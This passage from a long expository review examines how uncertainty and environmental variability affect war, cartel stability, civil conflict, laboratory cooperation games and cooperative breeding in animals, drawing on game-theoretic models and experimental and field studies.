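The chain continues only if each leader is just slightly more reluctant than the last. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that it runs through the whole population if, at every cost *c*, the share of leaders with lower costs multiplied by the loss is at least *c*. Suppose the loss is 1.5 and 1% of leaders are hawks. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, everyone attacks. If the other 99% have costs between 0.4 and 0.6, the average is almost the same, but a 1% chance of meeting a hawk is too small to make any of them attack.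 Peace is then possible but not guaranteed, because they would still all attack if they expected each other to. Moving from the narrow range of costs to the wide one is close to a mean-preserving spread in what leaders don't know about their rivals, and in this example it rules out peace.

Fear has the opposite effect when giving way is less harmful than fighting a war. A leader who suspects that the rival will attack then has a reason to hold back, and Baliga and Sjöström point out that uncertainty can promote peace in such cases by restraining greed. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on a similar fear that a limited war might escalate into all-out war even if neither side would choose it. That risk can deter both sides.

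### The security dilemma

Preparing for an attack can alarm a rival. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes how measures that make one state safer often make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could blockade any other country with valuable trade. If arms increase each side's first-strike advantage, they lower the level of suspicion at which either should attack.

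The dilemma can also lead states to seek control over places they don't otherwise want. Jervis gives the example of Japan, which expanded into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War partly because it couldn't count on supplies in wartime. He argues that this motive would disappear if some international authority could guarantee access. Gaining control can then give a state more to protect. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he heard of a new area Britain had to guard for the sake of the gateways of India, and that those gateways kept getting further from India.

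States that are hard to conquer can risk waiting. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let a potential aggressor reveal its intentions before acting, because the sea protected it. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so it claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller states. Both faced much the same unpredictability in Europe, but a mistake would have harmed Austria more.

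Leaders' beliefs about first strikes matter as much as the truth. In 1914, the continental powers thought whoever attacked first would gain a decisive advantage. But trenches and machine guns favoured the defenders, and Jervis argues that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

### Why rivals don't simply make a deal

Since war destroys value, two rivals should be able to find a division that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two parties dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning, so war is worth $30 on average to each. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon concludes that a theory of war between rational leaders must explain why they fail to agree on such a split.

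The two sides may disagree about who would win. If each were certain of victory, each would demand at least $80, and no split could satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff estimated a 50% chance of winning if Japan attacked at once. Japan couldn't easily correct Russia's mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army's quality, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

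Rivals may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. In the pasture game with *c* = 0.1 and no first-strike advantage, both herders prefer peace if each gets between 0.4 and 0.6. With a first-strike advantage of *f* = 0.08, each needs at least 0.48 to have no reason to strike, so only divisions between 0.48 and 0.52 are safe. If *f* is above 0.1, no division is safe. Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars, since even the leaders of 1914 had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other disputes harder to settle by narrowing the range of safe deals.

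Unpredictable battles may discourage war. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, a state that cares most about survival has more reason to settle. The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on whether leaders are unsure how a war would end or unsure whether the other side is about to start one.

### When talk helps

Fearon also finds it farfetched that two states would fight if each wanted peace and only needed to know that the other did too, because they could talk. But every leader, hawk or not, wants the rival to disarm and so has a reason to claim peaceful intentions. Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 paper shows that talk can work anyway. In their model, each leader announces "hawk" or "dove" before choosing whether to arm. The most aggressive leaders and the most peaceful both say "dove", while a group in between says "hawk".

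The in-between leaders mainly want to match what the rival does. If both leaders say "hawk", they stay unarmed, since each has revealed that they aren't one of the most aggressive. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. After two "doves", the peaceful leaders stay unarmed and accept a small risk, because the announcements have ruled out the in-between leaders, who would otherwise help fear spread.

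Suppose again that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival is 1.5. Without talk, everyone arms. By Baliga and Sjöström's equations, talk can keep both sides unarmed in about 68% of pairs if 1% of leaders are true hawks, and in 88% if 0.1% are. Talk therefore helps a great deal in this model, but it nearly eliminates the danger only when hawks are extremely rare. The model also always has an equilibrium in which neither side believes what the other says. Talk can't fix a faulty warning system, and it does little when the gain from a first strike is large. In their later paper, Baliga and Sjöström add that a third party who wants a conflict can use talk to provoke one.

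### Preventive war and hidden weapons

A state may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose two states divide 1 unit this year and 1 next year. A war this year would settle both years and cost each side 0.1. The declining state would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20% chance next year. War now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.5, to the declining state. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year. Next year its rival can offer it just 0.1, because war would then be worth only 0.2 × 1 − 0.1. Waiting therefore gives it at most 1.1, so it attacks even if its rival offers everything this year.

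Both states would prefer a deal in which the declining state got all of this year's unit and 0.6 of next year's. But the rising state would have no reason to hand over the 0.6 once it was strong. Neither state in this example is uncertain about anything, so unpredictability isn't necessary for a preventive war. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive war, pre-emptive attack and disputes over anything that affects future bargaining power, such as strategic territory.

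When states gain power by building weapons, war requires uncertainty about whether they are building them. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment. If a rival can see the investment, it would attack before the weapons were ready, so a state that foresees this doesn't start building. If the investment can be hidden, a state may be tempted to build in secret, and its rival may attack without conclusive evidence that it is doing so.

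Suppose two equal states each receive 0.5 a year for two years if they stay at peace. War now would leave each with a total of 0.9 on average, compared with 1 from peace. If one of them secretly arms, the other will get only 0.1 in the second year, for a total of 0.6. Waiting risks losing 0.4 to avoid a certain loss of 0.1, so attacking is better on average if the chance of a secret build-up is above 25%. If that chance is 30%, seven in ten of the states attacked will not have been arming. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, gave the example of Iran, which insisted that its nuclear programme was peaceful but would have said the same if the programme had been meant to shift the balance of power.

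### Agreements when the stakes vary

Agreements can break down even when no one fears an attack. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies firms that tacitly keep prices high. Undercutting the others is like defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the immediate gain from it is often greater when demand is high.

Suppose each firm earns the current stake when they all cooperate. A firm that cheats earns double the stake that year, but no one cooperates afterwards. Each year counts for 60% of the one before. If the stake is always 1, future cooperation is worth 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1.5. A firm that cheats gains an extra 1 now but loses 1.5 in future, so the agreement holds. Now let the stake be 0.2 or 1.8 with equal chance each year. The average is still 1, but in a high year a firm gains an extra 1.8 by cheating and loses at most 1.5.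 The firms will then expect the agreement to fail in the next high year, so future cooperation loses most of its value and they cheat in low years too.

The firms can save the agreement by aiming for less when demand is high. If they limit the high stake to 0.6, the average falls to 0.4 and future cooperation is worth 0.6, just enough to prevent cheating. The extra variation costs them 60% of what they could have earned together. More patient firms would lose less, and if each year counted for at least 65% as much as the one before, they could keep the full stakes.

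Variation damages cooperation here whether or not anyone can predict it. If high and low years strictly alternated, future cooperation would be worth only 1.2 in a high year, because a low year would always come next. The evidence from real markets is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner found that the behaviour of railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s was consistent with their theory, but *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions.

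### Bad years and permanent poverty

People who might fight over land are more likely to do so in bad years than in good ones. *Economic shocks and civil war* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) starts from the observations that poor countries have more civil wars and that civil wars tend to follow falls in income. A common explanation for both is that poor people have less to lose by fighting. The paper's model supports this explanation only for why wars follow falls in income.

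Suppose a group that attacks its neighbour loses its own harvest of 10 sacks that year and can expect to gain land worth 8 sacks, so it stays at peace. If the land were permanently half as productive, the group would lose 5 sacks by attacking and expect to gain 4, so it would still stay at peace. But if a drought halves only this year's harvest, the group would lose 5 sacks and still expect to gain 8, so it would attack.

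In the pasture game, fear also leads to conflict when shortfalls are temporary, but not when harshness is lasting. With *f* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.1, the threshold is 50%, and permanent poverty that halves both values leaves it there. A bad year that lowers only *c*, to 0.06, cuts the threshold to 17%. A good year that raises *c* by the same amount, to 0.14, raises the threshold to 64%. The average of the two is about 40%, so variation makes peace more fragile overall. A good year also can't undo a war that began in a bad one. Something other than lasting harshness must therefore explain why poor countries have more civil wars.

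*Commodity Price Volatility and Civil Conflict* (Morgan and Reinhardt, 2014) raises an objection that follows from Fearon's argument. If everyone can see that one side has become stronger, the other should make concessions and there should be no extra fighting. A visible drought should therefore lead to war only if something prevents a new bargain, such as doubt that either side will keep to it when the rains return.

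### Whether more weapons deter attack

Weapons make war more destructive, but they can also make a surprise attack more effective. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2010) finds that weapons always make peace easier to keep when both sides have the same information. When each side has slightly different information, and so can't be sure what the other will do, more weapons can make peace either easier or harder to keep.

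The pasture game helps show why. Suppose new weapons double *c* from 0.1 to 0.2. If *f* rises from 0.05 to 0.08, the threshold goes up from 50% to 60%, and peace is safer. If *f* rises to 0.15, the threshold drops to 25%. In both cases war costs more than a first strike gains, so two herders who were certain of each other would stay at peace. Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace when the two sides have different information. One possible reason is that a much stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, so it has less need to strike first.

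### What can keep the peace

Rivals can reduce the advantage of surprise, even if only one of them acts. With *f* = 0.08 and *c* = 0.1, a herder who visibly gives up his ability to surprise his neighbour, but can still be surprised himself, should attack only if the chance of being attacked is above 56%, up from 20%. The neighbour knows this and so has less to fear. Schelling drew the same conclusion about states, and suggested that the richer side might even pay to improve its rival's warning system. Jervis argues that states can protect themselves without threatening others if defence is easier than attack and others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

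Monitoring works by reducing suspicion. In the secret weapons example, inspections that lowered the chance of a hidden build-up from 30% to 10% would remove the reason to attack. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check how little evidence a crew needs before it fires. A weak state may also refuse to let them in. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small country can leave a stronger rival unsure whether it has advanced weapons, which may protect it without the expense of building them.

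Signals of peaceful intent are more convincing if an aggressor would be worse off for sending them. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that can't tell whether a rising state shares its interests. Limited containment, short of war, gives a hostile rising state less reason to pretend to cooperate, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, a moderate amount of control makes trust possible and avoids a preventive war.

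Jervis notes that dividing a large deal into smaller ones also reduces the temptation to cheat. The firms that couldn't cooperate over a stake of 1.8 could cooperate over two instalments of 0.9 if each could check that the other had kept to the first before starting the second.

Insurance can reduce the fear of waiting too long. Jervis discusses a proposal from the 1970s to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He expected it to make them more likely to stay, because no one would need to rush to leave before the others. In the pasture game with a threshold of 20%, a guarantor who repaid half of what a victim lost by being surprised would raise the threshold to 33%. If the guarantor repaid all of it, no amount of fear would justify striking first.

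Rivals can also insure each other against bad years. The group whose harvest had fallen to 5 sacks stood to gain 3 by attacking. A neighbour with a normal harvest could prevent this by giving it slightly more than 3 sacks, in instalments that would stop if it attacked. But if the drought halved both harvests, each group would need to receive over 3 sacks more than it gave, and no exchange between them could achieve that for both.

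## Laboratory experiments with people

In the models of drought and conflict, a group whose harvest failed could gain by attacking because it had less to lose at home. De Dreu, Gross and Reddmann (2022) created a similar situation in the laboratory in *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*. They ran two experiments with 462 people, most of them in their early twenties, and also analysed wars between states.

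### Attack when property is at risk

In each contest, three attackers faced three defenders, though the instructions called them only Group A and Group B. In every round, each person received 20 units and decided how many to invest in their group's effort. Nobody got invested units back. If the attackers' total was higher, they split whatever the defenders had not invested, and the defenders got nothing. Otherwise, everyone kept what they hadn't invested.

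The first experiment had 35 contests of 40 rounds each. In some rounds the attackers, the defenders or both had a 40% chance of losing whatever they had kept back. This risk did not apply to the attackers' winnings. The table compares the results with the equilibrium for players who care only about their own average earnings.

| | Observed, no risk to attackers | Observed, 40% risk | Equilibrium, no risk | Equilibrium, 40% risk |
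|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack per person | 7.83 | 11.04 | 5.41 | 10.25 |
| Rounds won by attackers | 39% | 76% | 37.5% | 53% |

Attackers who faced the risk invested more from the first round, before anyone had lost anything to it. Fewer of them invested nothing, and members of the same group invested more similar amounts. Cooperation within attacking groups therefore rose along with attacks on the other group, while defence hardly changed. Participants also reported more stress after rounds with the risk. When they imagined higher risk, they thought exploiting the other group was more justified, especially if they were attackers.

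De Dreu and colleagues report that the groups wasted 53% of their resources on conflict without the risk and 82% with it. But attackers who faced the risk invested only 55% of their units on average. Even if defenders had invested everything, the two sides together would have invested only 78% of their units, so the 82% figure probably includes units that the risk destroyed.

### What the risk changed

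The risk raised the variance of what people kept, but it also lowered the average. Someone who invested nothing would keep 20 units without the risk and an average of 12 with it. Investing a unit in attack therefore cost 0.6 units on average instead of 1, while the risk didn't affect any winnings. Even someone who didn't mind variance had a reason to attack more. To isolate the effect of variance, the experimenters could have compared the 40% risk with a guaranteed 40% tax on kept units, which would also leave 12.

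Similar arithmetic explains why the defenders' own risk made little difference. A defender who invests *y* units keeps 20 − *y* if the group survives and nothing if it doesn't. The risk multiplies a survivor's expected earnings by 0.6 whatever *y* is, so the best *y* stays the same. Selfish defenders would not respond to the risk either, so the lack of response is only weak evidence that unpredictability affects attack more than defence.

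De Dreu and colleagues recognise that the risk made attack a better investment, but argue that this can't fully explain how much attackers invested. They report that attack exceeded the equilibrium by 2.4 units per person without the risk and by 3.8 with it. The first figure matches the table (7.83 − 5.41), but the second does not, since 11.04 − 10.25 is only 0.8. An excess of 3.8 would imply an equilibrium of about 7.2. Selfish players would have raised their attacks by 4.8 units according to the paper's stated equilibria, while people raised theirs by 3.2. Attackers did win more often than the predicted 53%, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

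All members of a group faced the same risk in the first experiment, and this common fate might have drawn them together. The second experiment tested that explanation in 42 contests of 30 rounds. Defenders faced no risk. In half the attacking groups, every member started with a 40% risk, and in the other half, the three members started with risks of 20%, 40% and 60%. The mixed groups attacked more than the groups with equal risks, the opposite of what we would expect if common fate had caused the attacks. Members with a 20% risk in mixed groups even invested more than members with a 40% risk in equal groups.

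Self-interest could explain part of this, because a mixed group can draw on the member with a 60% risk, who gives up only 0.4 units on average for each unit invested. Self-interest less easily explains why members with a 20% risk would invest so much. De Dreu and colleagues interpret their behaviour as solidarity with the members at greater risk. That is reasonable, but it concerns how a group responds to unequal risks. In the second experiment, all attackers faced some risk, so there was no risk-free group for comparison.

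Winning a round in this experiment also lowered each attacker's risk by 5 percentage points, and losing raised it by the same amount. Attacking therefore gave them some control over the hazard itself. Yet attackers won only 49% of rounds, far below the 76% in the first experiment and close to the 53% predicted for selfish players facing a 40% risk.

Attackers in both experiments could only invest units or keep them. They couldn't insure each other or trade with the defenders, and De Dreu and colleagues acknowledge that the design offered no peaceful way to help the group. Defenders couldn't attack, so the attackers, unlike Schelling's householder facing a burglar, had no reason to fear being attacked. De Dreu and colleagues nevertheless describe the early attacks as pre-emptive.

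People seem reluctant to harm another group when they can help their own without doing so. In *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression*, Mifune (2022) gave 600 yen to each of 73 students in two groups. They could keep the money or put it into either of two pools. The experimenter doubled the money in both pools and divided it among the investor's own group, but the second pool also took money from the other group. On average, students kept 397 yen, put 148 into the harmless pool and 55 into the harmful one. Telling them that the second pool moved money from the other group to their own made no significant difference, and a second experiment had the same result. But the harmful pool brought the investor's group no more than the harmless one, whereas each of De Dreu's attackers could win up to 20 units. Mifune's students also faced no environmental risk.

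### Sharing variable harvests

Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2012), in *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange*, built a virtual world in which people gathered food from two patches and could give it away. One patch yielded more food on average, but its yield varied widely, while the other yielded less and varied little. People hardly ever shared food from the steady patch. Those who used the variable patch shared more and more as the experiment went on.

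The psychologist Robert Kurzban (2012) describes the setting in more detail in *Risk & Sharing*. Students controlled on-screen characters, which could chat when they stood close together. Players earned points for food they put in their own pots, but each pot held at most 18 units, which limited how much a lucky hunter could use. Players kept track of who had shared with them and gave more to those people.

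The software made theft impossible, so the players weren't giving food away to avoid having it stolen. Their preference for people who had shared before also suggests that they were building a kind of mutual insurance. But the variable patch also had a higher average yield, so some hunters may have shared because they had more than they could use. Separating that motive from insurance would need an experiment in which the patches have the same average yield and differ only in variability.

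A later experiment, reported in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018), added theft. Players whose harvests varied could give food, try to take it from others, or resist such attempts at a cost to both sides. Many began by taking, but over time they shifted to voluntary giving between partners who returned the favour, although the instructions didn't suggest this.

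That experiment comes closer than De Dreu's contest to offering a choice between cooperation and control. A thief who stopped taking food could gain a partner for the next bad harvest, whereas an attacker in the contest who stopped attacking got nothing from the defenders in return. The players' luck also varied separately, so one often had food when another did not. The experiment still doesn't show how much variance is needed for players to shift from taking to giving, or whether that shift would last through a shock that left everyone hungry at once.

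Partners also need a shared understanding of the arrangement. Cronk and colleagues designed a game about pooling risk in volatile conditions and found that common knowledge promotes pooling. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

### Paying for private protection

People who can protect themselves alone need partners less. In *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020) gave groups of four a shared problem. In half the groups, each member had 90 units and would lose any they had not spent if the problem went unsolved. The group could solve it for everyone by spending 180 units in total, or 45 each if split equally. In most rounds, members could instead buy protection for themselves alone, at a price of 75, 65, 55 or 45 units.

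When people couldn't buy private protection, 78% of groups solved the problem together. Fewer did as private protection became cheaper. At a price of 45, none of the groups with equal members cooperated, and 93% of members protected themselves. Private protection then cost the same as a fair share of the common solution and didn't depend on anyone else, so choosing it wasted nothing. At a price of 55, four people who each protected themselves would spend 220 units in total, compared with 180 for the common solution.

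In the other groups, two members had 120 units and two had 60. Even when private protection cost 45 units, 26% of these groups cooperated, and only 55% of members protected themselves. At 65 or 75 units, only the richer members could afford private protection. They tended to withdraw from the common effort when the poorer members contributed less, and the poorer members responded by contributing more. Gross and colleagues suggest that the richer members were partly using private protection to coerce the others, who couldn't protect themselves alone.

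Members could also vote to let an outsider decide for the group. In the unequal groups, 51% of poorer members and 37% of richer members were in favour, and groups handed over the decision only 30% of the time. Support roughly matched who stood to gain, since the outsiders' choices would have narrowed the gap between richer and poorer members.

The loss in these games was certain if the problem went unsolved, so the results show how cheap self-insurance affects cooperation, but not how variance does.

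### Hunger and lean seasons

Some experiments vary harshness. *Dying to cooperate* used an online game in which players had to find enough food to stay alive. They could hunt hare for a guaranteed 100 calories or join others to hunt stag for a 50% chance of 200. Players were more likely to hunt stag when their energy reserves were low, and harsher conditions strengthened this effect.

Hungry players may have chosen the stag more for its larger prize than out of a greater willingness to cooperate. Both options averaged 100 calories, but only the stag could save someone who needed more than that at once. Winterhalder and colleagues' model predicts the same choice even when no partner is involved.

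In *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms*, Bartoš had the same 207 Afghan farmers play sharing games in the lean season and again after the harvest, with the same sums at stake. The farmers shared about as much in the lean season as after the harvest, but were less willing to pay to punish people who shared unfairly. Bartoš points out that this leniency may protect those who can't afford to share, but may also weaken sharing over time. The farmers knew that the lean season came every year, so their behaviour is better evidence about harshness than about unpredictability.

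### Repeated games with mistakes

Unpredictability between partners can be easier to vary than hunger. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's move. Players saw the resulting move but not the one their partner had intended. After each round, there was a 7 in 8 chance of another with the same partner.

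In the games below, a player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 8. The third column shows how often players who had been cooperating continued after their partner's first defection, and the fourth shows how often players returned to cooperation after they had stopped.

| Chance that a move is reversed | Overall cooperation | Continued after a first defection | Returned to cooperation |
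|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Occasional mistakes did not reduce cooperation, because people became more forgiving. When mistakes were twice as common, cooperation fell, and about 23% of players used strategies that defect from the start, compared with 11% at the lower error rate.

Players forgave differently from the strategies in Nowak's models. Fudenberg and colleagues found no evidence of win-stay, lose-shift, even at payoffs where it is an equilibrium, and little sign that players forgave at random. Many waited for a second or third defection before retaliating, and several explained afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. A player who retaliates only after two defections in a row can be exploited by a partner who defects every second round, but waiting worked well enough against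 the people in these sessions. Cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones except when the gains from cooperation were small.

At the higher error rate, cooperation was 32% when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, 49% when it was twice the cost, and about 60% when it was 2.5 or 4 times the cost. At the lowest benefit, constant defection was the only equilibrium. People thus tolerated a good deal of noise only when the partnership was valuable.

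Mistakes also change average payoffs. Without mistakes, two players who always try to cooperate earn 6 points each per round, and two who always try to defect earn nothing. When 1 in 8 moves is a mistake, the cooperators earn 5.25 each and the defectors 0.75, so the advantage of cooperating shrinks from 6 points to 4.5. The fall in cooperation could come from this smaller advantage or from doubt about what partners meant to do.

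Another experiment, led by Rand and Fudenberg, helps separate the two explanations. Players' moves still sometimes went wrong, but their partners' intentions were visible. Cooperation was higher than when intentions were hidden, and about as high as in games without mistakes. Since outcomes were still noisy, most of the damage seems to come from doubt about the partner's intentions. An environment that makes it hard to tell whether a partner failed to cooperate by choice or through bad luck should therefore harm cooperation more than one that is equally variable but easier to observe.

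FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, and it succeeded.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

Sharing food protects people from shocks that hit them separately, but some threats harm everyone unless the group does enough to prevent them. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied such a threat with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

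Some groups knew both the threshold and the loss. For others, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, or the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with the average unchanged. The contest and foraging experiments did not use such mean-preserving spreads.

| Threshold | Loss | Average chips bought by a group | Groups sure to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
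| 150 | €10–20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold roughly halved contributions. When the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, no single chip is likely to be decisive. Once the group has reached 100, one more chip raises its chance of success by 1 percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from that, plus the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. All ten players together would gain €2 from it, so the group should still buy more.

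Before buying chips, members proposed a target for the group and each pledged an amount. With a known threshold and loss, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. With an unknown threshold and a known loss, 82% gave less than they had pledged. Proposals and pledges helped people coordinate when each already had a reason to keep their word, but didn't create that reason. A known threshold also left groups vulnerable to one unreliable member. In each of the two groups that failed to reach it, one member had given much less than promised.

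The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold could be anywhere within a range of *R* chips, one more chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is at least €1 only if *R* is no more than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using ranges of different widths, all centred on 150. When the range was 145 to 155, four of ten groups were sure to avoid the loss, and each of the others had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When it was 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those in the 2012 paper and probably come from the same groups, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

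In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups generally did worse when the threshold was uncertain, and worst when they also didn't know the probabilities of the possible thresholds. Groups did better when members signalled early that they were willing to contribute.

A more recent experiment let people respond to each other over time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, put 240 people into groups of six. Each person had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. The threshold was either $120 or equally likely to be any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $240, so again only the spread differed.

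Groups with the known threshold contributed $119 on average, and 90% of them reached $120. Groups with the uncertain threshold contributed $101, and only 30% reached $120. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that the best total for a group facing that uncertainty is about $107, not $120, because further contributions cost more than the added safety is worth. These groups came close to that total, although the selfish equilibrium was only about $11. They therefore contributed less mostly because the odds made it sensible, not because cooperation broke down.

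That doesn't contradict Barrett and Dannenberg, whose groups would have done best to buy all 200 chips but bought fewer than 80. Their players decided only once, with no chance to see whether others kept their promises. Hurlstone's players could watch each other for ten rounds, which may have helped them cooperate, though the payoffs also differed.

Hurlstone and colleagues also warned some groups halfway through that the threshold lay within a narrower range. A warning that it was between $84 and $156 made no significant difference. Groups warned that it was between $108 and $132 contributed significantly more in the remaining rounds than groups that got no warning, and 70% of them reached $120. But only 20% gave the $132, or $22 per member, that would have made them completely safe.

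## Field studies of animals that breed in groups

In cooperative breeding, more than two adults care for the same brood. The extra adults, called helpers, are usually grown offspring that stay with their parents and give up breeding for a season or more to feed or guard younger siblings. Fewer than 1% of mammal species breed this way, but enough bird species do for biologists to compare hundreds of species in different climates.

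### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour helping. Relatives are likely to carry the same genes, so a gene can spread by making its carriers help their relatives. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if *rb* is greater than *c*, where *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, *c* is the number the helper gives up, and *r* is their relatedness, which is 0.5 for full siblings and 0 for strangers. If a bird gives up one chick to help its full sister breed, the gene spreads only if the sister raises more than two extra chicks. If the recipient is a stranger, the gene spreads only if the helper ends up with more offspring of its own, which makes *c* negative.

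Hamilton's rule is compatible with more helping in either stable or variable places, because climate can change both *b* and *c*. In stable, crowded places, every good territory typically has an owner. A young bird that leaves home may then not breed at all, so it gives up little by helping (a low *c*). In variable places, unaided pairs typically fail in a drought, so help may add more offspring (a higher *b*).

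### Where group breeders live

In *Temporal variability drives the evolution of cooperative breeding in birds*, Rubenstein and Lovette (2007) compared 45 species of African starling and linked cooperative breeding to savannas, where rainfall varies widely. In *Climate and the distribution of cooperative breeding in mammals*, Lukas and Clutton-Brock (2017) cited a global study of birds by Jetz and Rubenstein (2011) that linked cooperative breeding to low and unpredictable rainfall, then looked for the same pattern in mammals. The table gives the median for each group of species, with rainfall as a multiple of the cooperative breeders' median.

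| | Cooperative breeders (32 species) | Monogamous species (117) | All non-cooperative mammals (1,351) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rainfall | 1 | 1.96 | 1.27 |
| Variation in rainfall within a year | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Predictability of rainfall between years | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

On all three measures, cooperative breeders differ significantly from monogamous species, from which they evolved, but not from non-cooperative mammals as a whole. When Lukas and Clutton-Brock put several climate measures into one model, only low rainfall remained significant. The mammal evidence therefore points more to harshness than to unpredictability, although the estimates for variability were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

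Even the link with low rainfall may be indirect. Mammals in dry places usually have litters instead of single young, and once the model included litter size, rainfall explained nothing more. Climate predicted whether grown animals that stayed in the group helped, but not whether they stayed. A critic objected to how the study classified shrews, but Lukas and Clutton-Brock (2017) replied in *Comparative studies need to rely both on sound natural history data* that changing the classification would not affect their conclusions.

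Staying and helping seem to be separate steps in birds too. In *Family living sets the stage for cooperative breeding and ecological resilience*, Griesser, Drobniak and colleagues (2017) classified 3,005 species. In 55% of them, the young leave once they can feed themselves. In 31% they stay longer but don't help, and in 13% they stay and help. The remaining 1% have helpers that are mostly unrelated to the breeders. The researchers reconstructed the birds' family tree and found that species almost never began helping without first living in families.

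Among birds, family living was more common where growing seasons were long and rainfall was plentiful and variable from year to year. That rainfall measure combines a high average with high variation, so we can't tell which one matters. Family-living birds that help raise others' young lived where plant growth varied more within a year, compared with those that don't help. This variation may just be seasonal, so it is weak evidence about unpredictability. The predictability of rainfall had no detectable effect on family living or helping.

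Some groups of species show the opposite pattern. *Environmental stability and the evolution of cooperative breeding in hornbills* (2013) found that hornbills cooperate more in climates that are stable within and between years. The paper suggests that their diet of fruit and meat, or their large bodies, may protect them from fluctuations that would harm small insect-eaters. According to *Climate, cooperation and social evolution* (Shen and Rubenstein, 2025), cooperative cichlid fishes are also more likely than other cichlids to live in stable places.

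### Whether cooperation came before the climate

Variable climates might cause animals to cooperate, but cooperative animals might also be better at settling in variable places. Some of the evidence fits the second explanation. Lukas and Clutton-Brock found that cooperative mammals live in three of 13 broad habitat types on average, compared with two for monogamous species. A larger share of cooperative species also live in artificial habitats (41% against 22%). Shen and Rubenstein cite research that found larger ranges and populations in birds that cooperate in harsh or fluctuating places than in non-cooperative birds, but not in birds that cooperate in stable places.

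Griesser and colleagues suggest another possibility. Many regions that are now rich in cooperative birds became less productive in the past. As the climate worsened, families already living there may have avoided extinction by starting to help, while many species that didn't help died out.

A map of living species can't easily show whether cooperative breeding evolved in unpredictable climates or cooperative species moved into them, because it leaves out extinct species. If cooperative species moved in, unpredictability affected where they live but didn't make them cooperative. To find out, biologists would need to establish whether each lineage began breeding cooperatively before or after its climate became variable.

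### Defending a territory and working together

Shen and Rubenstein think animals cooperate in both stable and variable places because cooperation has different benefits in each. In stable places, populations tend to be dense and good territories scarce. Group members gain by holding a territory that outsiders can't use, which Shen and Rubenstein call resource defence. In harsh or variable places, members gain more from working together to find food, keep warm or drive off predators, which they call collective action.

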